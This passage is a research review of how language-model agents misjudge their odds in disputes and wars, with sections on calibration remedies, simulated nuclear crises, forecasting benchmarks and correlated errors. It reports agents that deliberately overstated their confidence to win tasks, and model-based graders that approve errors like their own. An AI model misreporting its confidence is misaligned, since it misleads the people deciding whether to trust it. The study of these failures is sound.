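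Prasad and Nguyen also suggest that models may be overconfident because their training data contains few failures. Published solutions mostly work, and people seldom write up projects they abandoned. A model trained on such records could come to expect success, much as a historian who read only about victorious armies would.

Models may know little about themselves. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) finds that models' descriptions of their own behaviour predicted it less well than generic descriptions did. Even when a model could see measurements of its past behaviour, a separate analyst with the same measurements predicted its behaviour better on average. Ignorance alone would not make models overestimate their chances, but it would leave an existing tendency to do so uncorrected.

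Some overconfidence may be deliberate. *The Confidence Game* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents knew their true chance of being correct and chose what confidence to report to a user deciding whether to give them a task. They often exaggerated, because this could win them the work. Training such agents to estimate their odds better would not help, since they already knew them. Developers would have to change what the agents gain by exaggerating.

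### Asking models to consider failure

Several remedies prompt a model to think about how it could fail. In one version of the debates between copies, Prasad and Nguyen asked each model to consider both why it might win and why its opponent might. Confidence rose by 3 points during the debate, compared with 11 in the standard version.

Most of the optimism remained, though. The models started at 67% and ended at 70%, so two copies would still have had an average optimism gap of 0.4. Another prompt, which asked models to adopt a different perspective, limited the rise to 6 points, from 71% to 77%, but the final figure was slightly higher than with no remedy. A developer who measured only the rise would have counted this prompt as an improvement.

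Telling the models that their odds were exactly 50% worked better than either prompt, though their estimates still rose to 57%. An agent in a real dispute seldom has anyone to tell it the true odds.

Kaddour and colleagues asked the copies that reviewed finished repairs to search for faults before estimating whether the repairs worked. This lowered overconfidence by 13 percentage points for GPT-5.2 Codex, 15 for Gemini 3 Pro and 14 for Claude Opus 4.5. In one case, a reviewer with the ordinary instructions gave a repair that failed an 85% chance of working. A reviewer searching for faults noticed that another part of the program would discard the information the repair had added, and gave it a 25% chance.

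The search raised the cost of each review from $0.23 to $0.52 and still left all three models overconfident by at least 20 points. The extra cost would be trivial for a government considering a war. A planning system could have one copy of a model write a plan and another look for ways the plan would fail.

Models can also judge their chances more accurately when they make the estimate separately from doing the task. Xu and colleagues asked models how many of ten questions they could answer correctly, without asking for the answers at the same time. Averaged over nine sets of questions, the gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 23 to 13 percentage points for GPT-4o and from 33 to 14 for Claude 3. The method made estimates less accurate on some easy questions. Llama 3 answered 90% of college biology questions correctly, and its error grew from 1 point to 17 because its estimates became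 too low.

### Lower confidence and better discrimination

A remedy can lower a model's estimates without making it better at telling good chances from bad ones. Suppose an agent faces 100 disputes and would win 50 of them if it fought. It gains 1 from each victory, loses 1 from each defeat, and fights whenever it estimates its chance of winning at above 50%. In the first two rows of the table, 50 disputes look promising to the agent, and it would win 35 of them and lose 15. In the last two rows, 50 disputes look promising to a more discerning agent, which would win 45 of them and lose 5.

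| Agent | Estimate for promising disputes | Estimate for the others | Fights | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate discrimination, overconfident | 90% | 60% | 100 | 0 |
| The same agent with every estimate 25 points lower | 65% | 35% | 50 | 20 |
| Good discrimination, overconfident | 95% | 60% | 100 | 0 |
| Good discrimination, calibrated | 90% | 10% | 50 | 40 |

The overconfident agents fight in every case, so they gain nothing from their discrimination, meaning their ability to tell likely wins from likely losses. Lowering the estimates lets the first agent use the discrimination it already had to decide when to fight. Something similar seems to have happened in the contract experiment, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised its profits by accepting fewer contracts, although its discrimination did not improve.

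Researchers often measure discrimination by the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. A model whose estimates don't distinguish successes from failures scores 0.5, and one that always gives successes higher estimates scores 1. The moderate agent in the table scores 0.7 and the good one 0.9. The three models that Kaddour and colleagues tested scored between 0.51 and 0.58 when they reviewed finished repairs in the ordinary way.

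Searching for faults raised the score from 0.51 to 0.57 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 0.55 to 0.64 for Claude Opus 4.5, though with only 100 tasks these improvements could be due to chance. The search lowered both models' estimates more for repairs that failed than for those that worked. For GPT-5.2 Codex, it lowered estimates by about the same amount for both kinds of repair, so it added no useful information.

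A developer can get that kind of reduction more easily with statistics. Platt scaling uses past results to fit a curve that converts a model's stated confidence into a success rate. For GPT-5.2 Codex, this cut the calibration error to 0.01, compared with 0.30 after the search for faults. But because the model was so poor at telling its successes from its failures, the corrected estimates must have stayed fairly close to its average success rate of 35% for most tasks. An agent that estimates a 35% chance of success for every repair can be perfectly calibrated, but its estimates don't help anyone decide which repairs to trust.

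Training may improve both. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models to recognise which questions they could answer. This is difficult because the training can change the ability the model is judging. They found that reinforcement learning best balanced accurate self-assessment with preserving the model's ability to solve problems. The improvement carried over to the unfamiliar kinds of question they tried, but they did not test it in contests with an opponent.

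### Correcting estimates in a contest

Corrections based on solo tasks may not suit a contest, where the odds also depend on the opponent. If an agent overestimates its success at software repairs by 40 points, its developer should not simply subtract 40 points from its estimated chance of winning a lawsuit.

Debates between copies of a model are a better starting point for correcting overconfidence, because the developer knows that the copies' estimates of their chances of winning should average 50%, without having to judge who won. If the final estimates average 75%, the developer can subtract 25 percentage points from each. This would remove the average optimism in similar contests, but it would not make the model better at telling which contests it is likely to win, or account for an unusually strong opponent.

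Both sides may need to correct their agents' overconfidence. Suppose two equally matched agents each put their chances of winning at 75%, the prize is worth 100 and fighting costs each side 10. Each agent then demands at least 65. If only one company corrects its agent, the minimum demands are 40 and 65, which still add up to more than 100. If fighting costs each side 15, they are 35 and 60, and the agents can settle. But the overconfident agent then gets at least 60 and the corrected one at most 40. A company might therefore hesitate to correct its own agent first, even though correcting both would make settlement easier.

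## How language models judge opponents and forecast conflicts

An agent that judges its own abilities correctly can still demand too much if it underestimates what its opponent is willing to endure. Some researchers have tested how well language models predict an opponent's behaviour during a simulated crisis, and others have tested how well the models predict real events in which the models play no part.

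### Predicting an opponent's next move

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, announced an intended move and then chose its actual move, which could differ. Neither saw the other's choice until both had moved.

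The models chose from 30 moves, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. They saw only verbal descriptions of the moves, but Payne gave each one a numerical value so that he could score the forecasts. A full-scale conventional assault counted as 80, a limited nuclear strike as 450 and all-out nuclear war as 1,000.

| Model | Average size of error | Average underestimate of the opponent's move | Forecasts at least 200 points too low |
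|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | −6 | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 43 | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | −55 | 8% |

GPT-5.2 tended to expect less aggression than it met, Gemini tended to expect more, and Claude's overestimates and underestimates nearly cancelled out. So the models did not all tend to underestimate their opponents. But some of Claude's errors were large. When it underestimated an opponent, it was 172 points too low on average, compared with 135 for GPT-5.2.

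The steps on the scale are unevenly spaced. All-out conventional war is only 100 points above a return to pre-crisis positions, while a single step near the top can add 100 or more. A few wrong forecasts about nuclear action can therefore account for much of a model's average error.

The averages also depend on which opponents each model faced. In games without a deadline, Claude's moves averaged 187 points and GPT-5.2's averaged 78. A forecaster that expected 140 from every opponent would have underestimated Claude by 47 points and overestimated GPT-5.2 by 62, without assessing either model individually. GPT-5.2 faced an equally restrained opponent only when it played its own copy, so some of its apparent optimism may have come from playing less restrained opponents in its other games.

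Accidents may also have skewed the forecast scores. The simulation sometimes pushed a nuclear-level move one to three steps higher than the model had chosen, and nobody could have forecast a particular accident. If Payne scored forecasts against the final moves, all three models look somewhat more prone to underestimate escalation than they were.

### Leading models that mistook restraint for weakness

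Some of the most damaging errors came in games with a deadline, where the side holding more territory at the end would win. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models without a deadline but won six of eight with one, while its opponents kept predicting that it would show restraint.

In one 12-turn standoff, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11. GPT-5.2 had made a nuclear threat and not followed through, and Claude concluded that "their resolve may be cracking". Claude forecast that GPT-5.2 would carry out a nuclear demonstration, a move worth 250 points. GPT-5.2 instead threatened to destroy major cities, a move worth 850 points, and won the game.

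Gemini lost two games after underestimating how far GPT-5.2 would escalate. In one, it was ahead on territory and dismissed GPT-5.2's nuclear warnings as a bluff, much as MacArthur had dismissed Zhou Enlai's warning in 1950. It forecast all-out conventional war, but GPT-5.2 chose a campaign of tactical nuclear strikes, which an accident then turned into all-out nuclear war. In the other game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's false alarms might be hiding preparations for a real strike, but it still forecast nothing worse than a nuclear threat.

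These forecasts had some basis, since GPT-5.2 had often done less than it announced. But it had done so on turns when it still had time to wait. A side that is behind when time runs out loses everything, so a losing side has little reason to keep holding back near the end. Claude mentioned that desperation might change GPT-5.2's behaviour but barely adjusted its forecast.

### Why the crises are indirect evidence

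Payne asked the models to forecast moves but not to estimate their chances of victory, so nobody can calculate an optimism gap from these games. Expecting a mild opponent is related to mutual optimism because it lowers the losses a side expects from fighting and makes a hard demand look safer. When they were ahead, Claude and Gemini seem to have wrongly expected mild opponents.

In games without a deadline, the same expectation of restraint had a different effect on GPT-5.2, which showed restraint itself and lost. Gemini usually expected more aggression than it met, and Payne suggests this may explain its aggressive responses. If so, Gemini escalated more out of fear than optimism. Knowing only that a forecaster underestimates or overestimates its opponent's aggression is therefore not enough to tell whether it is more likely to fight.

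The games are also weak evidence about missed settlements. No model chose any of the eight moves that involved a concession, even when it was losing. The models may have overrated their chances, or they may have been responding to the scenarios, which warned that backing down would bring disaster, such as the loss of allies or the fall of the government. The available moves included ways to retreat but no way to divide the territory by agreement.

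### Attacking without expecting to win

The agents in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* faced a simpler choice between attacking and doing nothing. Maxim Chupilkin of the University of Oxford ran 320 games with GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini. An agent did best by attacking while its opponent did nothing, and worst by doing nothing while its opponent attacked. Both did better if neither attacked than if both did. Chupilkin varied the game in three ways.

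| Version of the game | Games that ended in conflict | Share of those in which only one agent attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown length | 65% | 48% |
| Three agents, unknown length | 81% | 22% |
| Two agents that knew there were ten periods | 100% | 35% |
| Two agents that could exchange messages, unknown length | 42.5% | 79% |

Each agent wrote down its private reasons before acting. Chupilkin sorted these into five categories: precaution or pre-emption, cooperation while the end is unknown, reasoning backwards from the last period, trust or signalling, and unclear cases. Expected victory was not a category, and agents had little reason to mention it because neither side was stronger and a mutual attack always had the same value. GPT-5 typically argued that attacking guaranteed it would avoid the worst outcome.

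In the basic version, 28% of the recorded reasons were about precaution or pre-emption and 51% were about cooperation. The first percentage understates how often fear lay behind an attack, because most entries came from peaceful games, which lasted longer. The 28 peaceful games would have generated 560 entries, and the 52 that ended in conflict only 106. Precaution is also hard to separate from greed, because an attack both protected the agent from the worst outcome and gave it a chance at the best one.

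Knowing the length of the game made conflict universal for a different reason, one close to a commitment problem. In the tenth and final period, an agent has no future cooperation to protect, so it should attack. If both agents expect that, they have no reason to hold back in the ninth period either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period.

Over all four versions, 96% of GPT-5's games ended in conflict, compared with 32.5% of Sonnet's. Sonnet had no conflicts in the basic version or the version with messages, but all of its games ended in conflict when it knew how long the game would last.

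### How well AI systems forecast from outside

AI systems forecast much better in 2026 than they did a year earlier, at least about events they are not involved in. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The best system came from the company Cassi AI, and others came from xAI and Google DeepMind. Most of these systems were more elaborate than a bare chatbot. Cassi's, for example, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines forecasts from several models.

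The institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, two years before the comparison. According to its earlier post, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the newest models had answered none of the same questions, so it compared scores after adjusting for difficulty. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a financial interest in the result, objected to the comparison in *Not So Fast*. It said the 2024 forecasters had worked largely alone, although teams consistently do better than individuals, and had seldom updated their answers.

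Good Judgment also suspected that AI systems were copying market prices. Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, where the current price is already a good forecast. GPT-4.5, an older model, had given forecasts that correlated 0.994 with the prices it was shown. *The Copier Line* (2026) compared 527 entrants with the market prices and found that none clearly beat them. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. The market price may therefore explain much of the accuracy of both on these questions.

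The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids the problem of an old baseline by having humans and AI systems answer the same questions in the same season, with the humans' forecasts hidden. In spring 2026, it compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the best bots on 99 questions. The humans led by 1.25 points per question, down from 20 points a year earlier. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the lead shrank to 0.26 points in the summer. Neither 2026 lead was statistically significant. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in the summer, but as a group the best systems are now about as accurate as leading human forecasters.

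An AI adviser that does well on Metaculus may still be unable to predict who would win a war. A typical Metaculus question was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter. A government in a crisis needs to know what would happen *if* it fought, and *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026) lists conditional forecasts of this kind among the abilities that researchers still need to test. There may also be no market price to consult. If there were, two opposing agents that both copied it would have no optimism gap, even if the price was wrong.

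### Forecasts of real wars

Outside observers can also be too optimistic about a war. In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) tested models on the first days of the 2026 Middle East conflict, which began after the models' training data ended. They picked 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March and wrote 42 questions about what would happen next. For each moment, they gave the models only news already public at that point.

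Some models predicted escalation before the fighting began. But early on they tended to predict rapid containment, and their forecasts shifted towards a longer war of attrition as more news arrived. They were more reliable on economics and logistics than on political signalling among many governments, which matters most for judging whether an opponent will give way.

The models had no side in the war, and neither did the foreign observers who expected Russia to win quickly in 2022, so loyalty can't explain the models' error. If both governments' advisers shared such an expectation, each government would underestimate the losses from fighting, and the bargaining range would narrow.

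Models can do much worse on wars that receive little attention. In *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, Nemkova (2026) asked two older models, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o, whether conflict deaths in a country would rise at least 30% above their recent level in the next month. Coverage of the 22 countries ranged from 0.29 English-language articles per violent event or protest in Myanmar to 63.9 in Israel. Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases from the least-covered countries, but it happened in only 53. GPT-4o never predicted escalation in the 120 cases from the most-covered countries, so it missed all five escalations that occurred.

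In this test the models received only a country's name and a date, which put them at an unfair disadvantage against a simple statistical model that used figures on recent violence and did better overall. But when Nemkova gave them three months of event counts, their overall accuracy fell. They seem to have relied on a fixed estimate for each country and handled new evidence badly, like a debater that puts its chances at about 70% whoever it faces. Newer systems that search for news may not have this fault, but a good average score on a general test would not show whether they do.

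### Is there a gap between participants and observers?

Language models in debates grew more confident as they argued, and Claude and Gemini misread GPT-5.2 when accuracy mattered most, while forecasting systems matched leading human forecasters. Together, these results may seem to show that language models judge contests better as observers than as participants, but the comparison may not justify that conclusion.

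But the two sets of results differ in almost every other way. The best outside forecasters are specialised systems that use search tools and several models, while the participants in the crises were single models, some of them older by a year or more. The outside questions were mostly about slow-moving public events. In the crises, an opponent was trying to deceive the forecaster, and a forecast could change the forecaster's own move, which could then change the opponent's next move. Payne's error in points also measures something different from Metaculus's scores.

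Some results point the other way. Claude's predictions about its opponents had almost no average bias, even though it was playing against them. Kaddour and colleagues found that copies of a model were far too optimistic about repairs made by other copies, so judging another copy's work did not remove the optimism. Llama and GPT-4o also misjudged wars in which they took no part.

Better evidence comes from studies that change a model's position and keep the question the same:

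- *Strangers to Themselves* asked models to predict their own behaviour and that of a generic AI agent. On six tests of harmful behaviour, the predicted rates were 0.15 lower for the model itself. On a test of capability, naming the model raised the predicted score. The researchers added this analysis after seeing the data, so it needs repeating.
- *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) had eight models judge whether an argument would change someone's mind, first playing that person and then as an observer. All eight judged persuasion less likely as observers.
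- *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment* (2026) reports that a model's assigned role affects how it explains failures. It compares this to a human pattern, in which people who act blame circumstances and people who watch blame the actor.

If AI agents at war followed the human pattern, the loser of a battle would blame its defeat on bad luck and keep its estimate high, while the winner would treat the result as proof of the loser's weakness. The optimism gap could then persist despite evidence that should close it.

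A model's position affects its judgments, and in the first of these studies it led the model to judge itself more favorably. None of the studies tested estimates of the chance of winning a fight, so a gap between participants and observers in contests is plausible but not yet established.

### Testing the same model in both positions

A direct test would have one model forecast the same contest as a participant and as an observer. Two copies would play a dispute in which each has some private information about its strength and can either settle or fight. Before each decision, each player would state its chance of winning, the opponent's likely next move and the worst terms it thought the opponent would accept. Researchers would then give fresh copies exactly what each player had seen, tell them that they were outside observers, and ask the same questions. *OptimismBench* (2026) has suitable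 instructions for the observers, telling the model that it is not a participant and should estimate the outcome regardless of whether it would be good or bad for those involved.

Suppose the answers at one point in a dispute were these:

| Who gives the estimates | A's chance of winning, from A's information | B's chance of winning, from B's information | Optimism gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two players | 70% | 65% | 0.35 |
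| Observers with the same information | 60% | 55% | 0.15 |

The observers know no more than the players, so if this difference persisted over many disputes, 0.20 of the gap would come from being a participant. The other 0.15 might come from private information or from a bias the model has both as a player and as an observer. If fighting cost the two sides a combined 20% of the prize, the players could not settle using their own estimates, but they could using the observers' estimates.

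Researchers would also need to check whose estimates were accurate. They could restart the dispute from the same point many times, play out the fight each time, and compare both sets of estimates with the results. Otherwise, observers might look better merely because they were more cautious. Half the observers should estimate the chance that A wins and half the chance that B wins, since the answers Friedman's officials gave depended on which outcome he asked about.

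Observers should make forecasts both with and without access to the players' private reasoning, because an observer that reads a page of A's arguments for why it will win may become as confident as A. If observers were well calibrated without those arguments and overconfident with them, the overconfidence would come from the arguments rather than from having a stake in the outcome.

Forecasts are also harder to assess in live play, because a player's forecast influences its move and everything that follows. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) uses a simple game where one player tries to match the other's choice, and scores a model's forecasts both during play and on recorded games that its forecasts cannot alter. The opponent is a program whose exact probability of each move is known, so the study can score a forecast against the true odds instead of a single outcome. The same approach would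 work for disputes if at least some of the opponents were programs.

If observers proved more accurate, a company could have a separate copy of the model, with no role in the dispute, make the estimate instead of the negotiating agent. This would cost little, but it would not remove mistakes that the model makes regardless of its role, such as a false belief about how well a new weapon works.

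## Errors shared by agents built on the same models

Suppose two rival governments, A and B, take their estimates from copies of the same model, and the model overrates A's new missile. A's true chance of winning is 55%, but A's copy estimates it at 70%. B's copy makes the same mistake and estimates B's chance at 30%. Both estimates are off by 15 percentage points, but they add up to 100%, so the optimism gap is zero. B may accept worse terms than it needed to, but the two sides can still settle.

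Suppose instead that the model judges the missile correctly but overestimates the chances of whichever side it works for by 15 percentage points. A's copy estimates A's chance of winning at 70%, B's copy estimates B's at 60%, and the gap is 0.3. The copies share an error in both cases, but only the second makes war more likely.

### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

Let *w* be A's true chance of winning. Let *x* and *y* be the errors that A's and B's agents make about that chance for reasons unrelated to which side they are on. Let *s* and *t* be the amounts by which each agent favours its own side. Then:

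A's estimate of its own chance = *w* + *x* + *s*

B's estimate of A's chance = *w* + *y* − *t*

B's estimate of its own chance = 1 − *w* − *y* + *t*

Adding the two sides' estimates of their own chances and subtracting one gives:

optimism gap = (*x* − *y*) + (*s* + *t*)

The true odds cancel out. The two agents' errors about A's chance are subtracted from each other, so they also cancel if they are equal, but the agents' biases in their own favour are added together.

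The table shows how often the gap exceeds the costs of fighting if those costs total 20% of the prize and *x* and *y* each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.15. If their correlation is *ρ*, their difference has a standard deviation of 0.15 × √(2(1 − *ρ*)), which shrinks to zero as *ρ* approaches 1.

| Each side's bias in its own favour | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 | Correlation of 0.9 |
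|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 9% | 0.1% |
| 0.05 | 32% | 25% | 7% |
| 0.10 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.15 | 68% | 75% | 93% |

Correlated errors keep the gap close to the combined bias. A settlement is therefore nearly certain when the combined bias is well below the costs, and very unlikely when it is well above them. In the last row, independent errors sometimes prevent a war by making one side pessimistic enough to offset the bias, but correlated errors seldom do. In Prasad and Nguyen's experiment, the initial confidence of copies that debated each other was about 14 points too high on average, which would put them close to this row.

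Even copies of one model may disagree for good reasons, because *x* and *y* reflect any private information the two sides have given them.

### How similar models' mistakes are

Models make correlated errors when they err on the same cases and in the same direction more often than chance would produce. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models answering questions with three wrong options, pairs did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. Among 349 models on a second set of questions, mostly with nine wrong options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

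Models from the same company shared more mistakes, but using models from different companies removed only part of the overlap. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. More accurate models also shared more mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend among 130 models, using a measure that subtracts the agreement expected from two models' accuracy alone.

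The pattern persists in newer models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses was better. Each model was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. In a larger group of leading models, adjusting for question difficulty hardly changed the correlation on the same data set, so the shared errors don't seem to come only from questions that are hard for every model.

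Nobody has established why the errors are so similar. Hammond and colleagues point to the large overlap in training data and to models that learn from text other models have written. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that separately developed systems seem to process information in similar ways.

Copies of one model probably share more errors than different models do, but the size of the difference varies between studies. *Hidden Clones* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images and found an error correlation of 0.67 within model families and 0.53 across them. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found a smaller difference on a mixed set of text questions, with correlations of 0.53 within families and 0.46 across them.

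*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports that Claude's and Gemini's deviation scores on 62 tasks were almost uncorrelated (0.12), while scores within a group of other models had an average correlation of 0.90. Two governments that chose different models might therefore get nearly independent errors or very similar ones, and they could not tell which from the developers' names.

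### Which figures apply to the odds of winning

Most of these correlations concern right and wrong answers, so they can't go directly into the table, which uses the correlation between errors in estimated odds. Spiro (2026) came closer to measuring this in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* by asking GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 forecasting questions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77.

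That figure is too high for this purpose, because Spiro measured each error against what happened, not against the true odds. If two forecasters correctly give every toss of a fair coin a 50% chance of heads, both will miss each outcome by 50 points in the same direction, so their measured errors will correlate perfectly even though neither has made a mistake.

The optimism gap depends on how far two models disagree when they answer the same question, not on the true odds. In *LLM-SoccerArena*, Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues (2026) had seven models from different companies forecast all 104 matches of the 2026 football World Cup. The models' probabilities had an average correlation of 0.943. The average divergence they report implies that two models' probabilities for the same result typically differed by less than 10 percentage points.

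Opposing governments' advisers would seldom produce a gap of 0.2 if they disagreed as little as the football forecasters did and favoured neither side. But the forecasters worked from public information and had no team of their own. Their result suggests that different models interpret the same evidence in much the same way, which would remove one source of mutual optimism but leave private information and bias towards one's own side.

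### Shared habits that become self-favouring

A model can overestimate its own side's chances simply because it leans towards answering yes. All three of Spiro's models did this, as Friedman found officials do. GPT-4o overestimated the chance of a yes by an average of 12 percentage points, Claude by 7 and Gemini by 14. If the habit carried over to wars, and A's government asked GPT-4o "Will we win?" while B's government asked Gemini the same question, the result would be an optimism gap of 0.26. If both governments asked "Will A win?", the two errors would nearly cancel, because both would favour A. Asking each model about both victory and defeat, and scaling the answers so that they add up to 100%, would remove much of this error.

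The models are old, and the tendency may partly reflect the kinds of events people write forecasting questions about, so developers would need to check whether newer systems share it.

Models also share habits in how they describe themselves. *Strangers to Themselves* tested 12 models on nine kinds of behaviour, such as giving in to pushback or breaking a rule while using tools. It compared each model's predictions about its own behaviour with what the model did. A correlation of 1 would mean the predictions tracked the behaviour perfectly.

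| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, given only a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, shown the exact test items | 0.24 |
| The model, shown the items but asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models, shown the items and asked about themselves | 0.35 |

When a model describes itself, it seems to draw mostly on a general idea of how AI assistants behave, which other models largely share. The three leading models in the study were no better at identifying which tendencies were their own.

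Where models behave alike, a general idea of what models find hard is a reasonable guide to how any one of them will perform. On questions of knowledge, the models mostly struggled with the same subjects, so self-knowledge could have added little. It would have been useful on two tests of following a company's policies while using tools, where the models differed widely.

Two negotiating agents could therefore describe their own strengths in nearly the same words even if one was much better at the task in dispute, so their descriptions would not help them agree on which was stronger. If each then adjusted the general picture in its own favour, as the models in this study tended to, the adjustments would enter the gap as *s* and *t*. Each agent's record against comparable opponents would be better evidence than its own account.

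### When both sides are wrong about the costs

When both agents underestimate the losses from war, both demand more, so this shared error doesn't cancel out as a shared error about who would win does. Suppose the combined losses would be 20% of the prize, but both agents expect 10%. If their estimates of victory are unbiased and their errors have a correlation of 0.9, underestimating the losses raises the chance that no settlement satisfies both from 0.1% to about 7%. If the errors are independent, the chance rises from 17% to 32%.

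Underestimating the costs of war also makes hard bargaining look safer. In the earlier risk-return example, A made a low offer if it thought the chance that B was strong was below 67%. If both sides expect half the real costs, that threshold rises to 80%. An A that puts the chance at 75% then makes the low offer and runs a 75% risk of war, whereas with accurate cost estimates it would have made the generous offer and kept the peace.

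Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, give some reason to expect shared errors of this kind. They asked 15 models to estimate quantities that nobody would know exactly. Across 529 questions, errors correlated at 0.91 between two answers from the same model and at 0.59 between answers from different models. Every model tended to overestimate quantities below about two million and underestimate larger ones.

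If models estimated war losses in the same way, they would underestimate losses most for the most destructive wars. But the models tested were fairly small, and Fortuna and Bertalanič did not ask them about wars. The direction of the error might also depend on the units, since the same loss is a large number in dollars and a small one in billions of dollars.

Models can also share errors about how long a war will last. The models that Li, Li and Zhou tested on the 2026 Middle East conflict initially tended to predict that it would be contained quickly. Two governments advised by such models could agree about who would win but still reject a deal for another reason, such as a commitment problem. The war could then last much longer than either expected. Comparing their estimates would not reveal the error, because the estimates would match.

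### What a second opinion is worth

A cautious government that asks another model to check its planner's forecast may find that the models agree even when the forecast is wrong. In Kaddour and colleagues' study of software repairs, three models that predicted success or failure in advance gave the same answer 87% of the time, but only 13% of those unanimous predictions were correct.

Hossain and colleagues' figures are less extreme but still show how much correlated errors reduce the value of a second judge. If two judges are each wrong 8% of the time and their errors are independent, the second will repeat only 8% of the first one's errors. If their errors have a correlation of 0.56, it will repeat about 60% of them. The second judge still catches some errors, but its agreement is much weaker evidence than it appears.

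A checker that shares a model's mistakes also tends to approve them. Goel and colleagues had models grade one another's answers without an answer key. One Qwen model graded a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct 71% of the time, but a more capable Llama model's only 67% of the time. All nine models tested as graders gave higher grades to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy.

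Consulting many models does not eliminate shared errors. All 67 of Chen's models, from 21 providers, failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. The correlations between pairs of models predicted that all would fail on only about 2.3%. A government that checked its AI advisers for shared errors two at a time would therefore underestimate the chance that they would all fail together.

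Debate among copies of the same model can hide their shared errors by bringing the copies into agreement. When Fortuna and Bertalanič let teams of copies debate their estimates for three rounds, disagreement within the teams fell by 93%, but the error the copies shared did not change. Averaging the answers of 30 copies before any debate reduced the typical error by only 1.7%. It would have reduced the error by about three-quarters if the answers had been unbiased and independent on each question.

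An adviser that differs from the others can be more useful to a group than a more accurate one. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) searched for the best combination of five forecasts from a pool of five models, using 113 questions about world events. Grok 4 ranked only third by itself, but excluding it worsened the best combination's score by about 1.7 points. Excluding GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro worsened the score by less than 0.1, because the remaining models made forecasts very similar to those of the excluded model.

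Hossain and colleagues found that leading models shared few errors with small open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Adding five small models to six leading ones roughly doubled the independent evidence. But on one of the two data sets, the best majority vote still came from GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone, because the small models were wrong much more often.

A government could look for a suitable second adviser before any crisis. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models by compressing their answers to open-ended prompts. Two texts with similar patterns take up less space when compressed together, so the method can measure how alike two models are without using correct answers. The least similar pairs shared about half as many wrong answers beyond chance as the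 most similar pairs. The overall relationship between similarity and shared errors was modest, so the method could help narrow a list of candidates but could not certify that two advisers were independent.

Comparing forecasts with known outcomes is a stronger check, but it also has limits. Fortuna and Bertalanič used questions with known answers to correct each model's overall tendency to guess too high or too low. The correction removed that tendency but not the errors on individual questions. A planning system corrected using the costs of past wars could still badly misjudge the next one, and so could the enemy's system.
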